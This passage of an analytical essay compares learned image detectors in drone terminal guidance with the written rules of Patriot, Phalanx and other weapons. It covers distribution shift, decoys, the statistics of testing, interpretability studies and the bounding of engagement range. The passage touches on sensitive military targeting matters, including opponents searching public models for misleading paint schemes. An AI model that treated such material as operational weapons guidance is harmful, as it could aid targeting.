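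The direction of this fall was foreseeable. The researchers describe Kust4K as close to the training images and VTUAV as far from them, and the scores follow that order. The size of the fall could not have been predicted without running the test. The researchers reduced the loss by using software to turn colour pictures from the new settings into artificial infrared images. Varying those images raised the VTUAV score by up to another 3.3 points, but it remained below that of a detector trained on real infrared images from VTUAV. To use this method, a unit needs colour footage of the place where it will fight, taken from about the right height.

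Liezenga and colleagues tested eight families of public detectors on 3,316 frames of military vehicles, including T-72 tanks, recorded in France and Norway. No public model could have seen these frames in training because only the project's partners hold them. The best detector scored nearly 30. Extra training on civilian drone pictures improved results on aerial footage but worsened them on ground footage. All the aerial footage came from France and all the ground footage from Norway, some of it in snow, so the effect of viewing angle cannot be separated from that of location.

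The researchers conclude that training on images from the intended setting is still crucial. They used the military footage only for testing, so they had no detector trained on it for comparison, but Eker and colleagues' results support their conclusion. The gain in one view and loss in the other resemble the effects of the Patriot updates that improved performance against some threats and reduced it against others.

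Published scores often do not predict such a drop. *SULAND v2* (2026), a study of surface-mine detection from drones and ground robots, notes that few studies in its field have tested detectors under changed conditions, such as different soil, vegetation, shadows, season or slope, so reported performance may not show which detectors are more robust.

CSIS reports that fog, rain, snow and darkness can significantly reduce what ordinary cameras and infrared sensors show. These conditions combine at the front. CSIS says target recognition now works from an average of one kilometre in combat, compared with two kilometres in the best conditions.

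Weapons with written rules have also performed worse in new places. Sea Wolf's automatic tracking largely failed among the hills of Falkland Sound, and Patriot's logic came from a system built for the edge of space. For those weapons, though, an engineer could trace the loss of performance to a quantity, such as the width of a radar beam or the hours since start-up, and calculate roughly where the weapon would fail. An engineer usually cannot do this for an image detector, and could not predict from a score of 50.8 on one set of pictures that it would score 25.6 on the next.

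### What an opponent can do

Both armies in Ukraine set out inflatable tanks and false artillery positions. CSIS claims that AI software counters decoys and camouflage that would fool the human eye, but it also lists decoys among the main obstacles because they confuse both algorithms and operators. Both claims can be true if the software recognizes decoys it has seen before but can be fooled by new ones. The report describes frequent retraining on new footage as opponents change their methods, which suggests that each improvement in recognition is temporary.

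An opponent can also study the software. According to Breaking Defense (2025), Ukrainian developers have retrained publicly available models on their own combat data. Russian engineers can download the same public models and look for paint schemes or shapes that mislead them. Some of those tricks might also work on the retrained versions, though retraining could make them ineffective. Developers encrypt the software on the drones to prevent copying, which should also make it harder to search directly for weaknesses.

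Written rules can be deceived in simpler ways, such as with chaff or by jamming IFF. An opponent who learned the minimum speed at which Phalanx engages a target could design a missile to fly slower. But the owner of a written rule knows what to keep secret and can work out what an opponent would gain from learning it, whereas the owner of an image recogniser has no list of the pictures that would fool it.

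### How many trials before use

A camera-based system has a large advantage in testing because people can record its inputs cheaply. Hale (2026), in *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used*, reports that a company plans to train targeting models on 500,000 hours of video from the war. One picture a second would give 1.8 billion pictures, though pictures taken a second apart are nearly identical. If each ten minutes of video counts as one independent case, there are three million cases. Developers would need most of these for training. If they kept a tenth for testing and the model made no mistakes on it, the upper bound on its error rate would be about ten per million.

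The difference between pictures and independent cases matters in the smaller studies too. Liezenga and colleagues' 3,316 frames came from 80 videos. With no errors, the upper bound on the error rate would be about 0.09 per cent if every frame were independent, and 3.7 per cent if only the videos were independent. Eker and colleagues kept only every tenth frame of one collection because consecutive frames varied so little.

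Testing on footage has other limits. Drones record video mostly when the weather lets them fly, so fog is likely to be rarer in the recordings than in the war. A recording also can't show how the view changes when the software steers the drone, which takes a simulator or a real flight. Live trials are possible because the drones are cheap, with a guidance module costing between $50 and $100. To support a claim that a locked drone hits the wrong object less than 1 per cent of the time, a tester would need about 300 flights without such an error, with other vehicles around the target. That is 3 per cent of the 10,000 AI-equipped drones Ukraine ordered in 2024.

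Engineers could replay recorded radar tracks through written logic in the same way. The practical difference is how often the software changes. When a new drone type appears, the developers of Zvook, a Ukrainian network of microphones that recognises aircraft by their sound, need about a week to collect enough recordings for retraining. They then update all the sensors remotely. Retraining changes weights throughout the model, so the count of clean trials starts again. In written logic, an engineer who changes one threshold can sometimes show that the rest of the program is unaffected, but the incomplete change to Patriot's clock shows that this can't be assumed.

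### Seeing a model's workings and foreseeing its mistakes

People who favour readable rules assume that a person who can see how a system works will notice when it is about to go wrong. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested a version of this assumption in randomised experiments with 3,800 participants. The researchers registered their plans beforehand, which prevents them from choosing the analysis after seeing the results. Participants had help from a predictive model. The models all gave the same answers, but they differed in whether they used few or many inputs and whether participants could see their inner workings.

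The participants who saw a clear model with few inputs were better at working out what it would predict, but no better at following it when that was to their benefit. Those who could see the model's workings were worse at noticing and correcting its sizeable mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

These results distinguish working out a model's answer, which requires only the model and its inputs, from noticing that the answer is wrong, which requires attention to something outside the model, such as an unusual feature of the case. For example, anyone can work out which jets the invented battery rule will fire on without considering whose jets they are.

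The participants in these experiments were in a position closer to a console crew's than a software engineer's, because they had not built the models and judged one prediction at a time. Engineers with checking tools and weeks to work may well get more from transparency, as the analysts of the TCAS specification did when they found a wrong inequality sign. But in Knight and Leveson's experiment, most of the programmers who estimated their own program's reliability got it wrong, even though they had access to the code.

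The weapons record is consistent with few inputs being an advantage, since an officer can remember Phalanx's three tests but no crew could memorize Patriot's million lines of code.

### How large the gap is

In his essays on missile defence, David Parnas makes the fullest case that hand-written software deserves less trust than its readability suggests. All his objections also apply to neural networks. John Hawley's judgement that Patriot's engagement algorithms were brittle supports Parnas's view, as do the problems that two working programs, Aegis and CEC, caused each other in 1998.

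One view is that failures come from the setting and from how systems are joined, so learned and hand-coded software differ less than people claim. The cases support most of this view. Patriot's programmers could not have learned from reading their code that a jet's transponder had lost power. But some faults were in the written logic itself. In the Dhahran failure, the programmers had mixed two conversions of the clock, and in collision avoidance the reversal rules were badly chosen. People found these faults by reading the logic, but only after something had gone wrong.

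The opposing argument is that people can bound and audit a written rule and state its operating envelope, and that a learned component adds new failures without removing the old ones. Leveson and Heimdahl's work on the TCAS specification supports this argument in practice.

A designer can put written limits around a learned model, so the advantage of bounding does not have to come from the recognition software. If a drone may lock on only within 500 metres and disarms itself beyond that distance, whatever it hits lies inside an area of about 0.8 square kilometres. At ZIR's maximum of three kilometres, the area is 28 square kilometres. With one civilian vehicle per square kilometre, about one vehicle is at risk in the first case and 28 in the second, even with an identical recognition model. An expert quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* made the same point about longer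 flights, warning that an error during 200 kilometres of independent flight could endanger friendly forces or civilians. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) judged that machine learning scales best on narrow, predictable tasks, and following a vehicle that a pilot has already chosen is a narrow task.

Written rules have a clearer advantage in auditing. After an accident, an investigator who has the drone's model and its video can run the model on the video and reproduce the mistake. That establishes what happened, but it does not identify a condition to correct or the other pictures that would produce the same mistake. With the written rule for anti-radiation missiles, an investigator could list every combination of speed and angle that would have caused a launch.

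Stated operating limits are less common than the argument implies. Patriot may never have had one for running time. Makers of learned systems also publish limits. VGI-9, a widely used Ukrainian guidance system, can follow targets moving at up to 80 kilometres an hour, and ZIR's system can follow them at up to 64. Speed is easy to measure, but the TNO results suggest that the limits should also cover the camera's height and the kind of scene, which are harder to express as a number.

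Terminal guidance removes an old failure, since jamming no longer ends the attack, and every published figure indicates that more drones hit their targets as a result. It also introduces a new failure, in which the lock moves to the wrong object and the drone hits that instead, whereas jammed drones mostly hit nothing. If guidance raised the share of drones that hit the chosen target from 20 to 75 per cent, and the share that hit another vehicle from 1 to 3 per cent, a unit that had to destroy 100 targets would launch about 133 drones instead of 500 and hit four other vehicles instead of five. If the share hitting another vehicle rose to 5 per cent, the unit would hit almost seven. Whether the learned component makes the weapon more dangerous to bystanders therefore depends on how often drones hit the wrong object, which hit rates don't measure.
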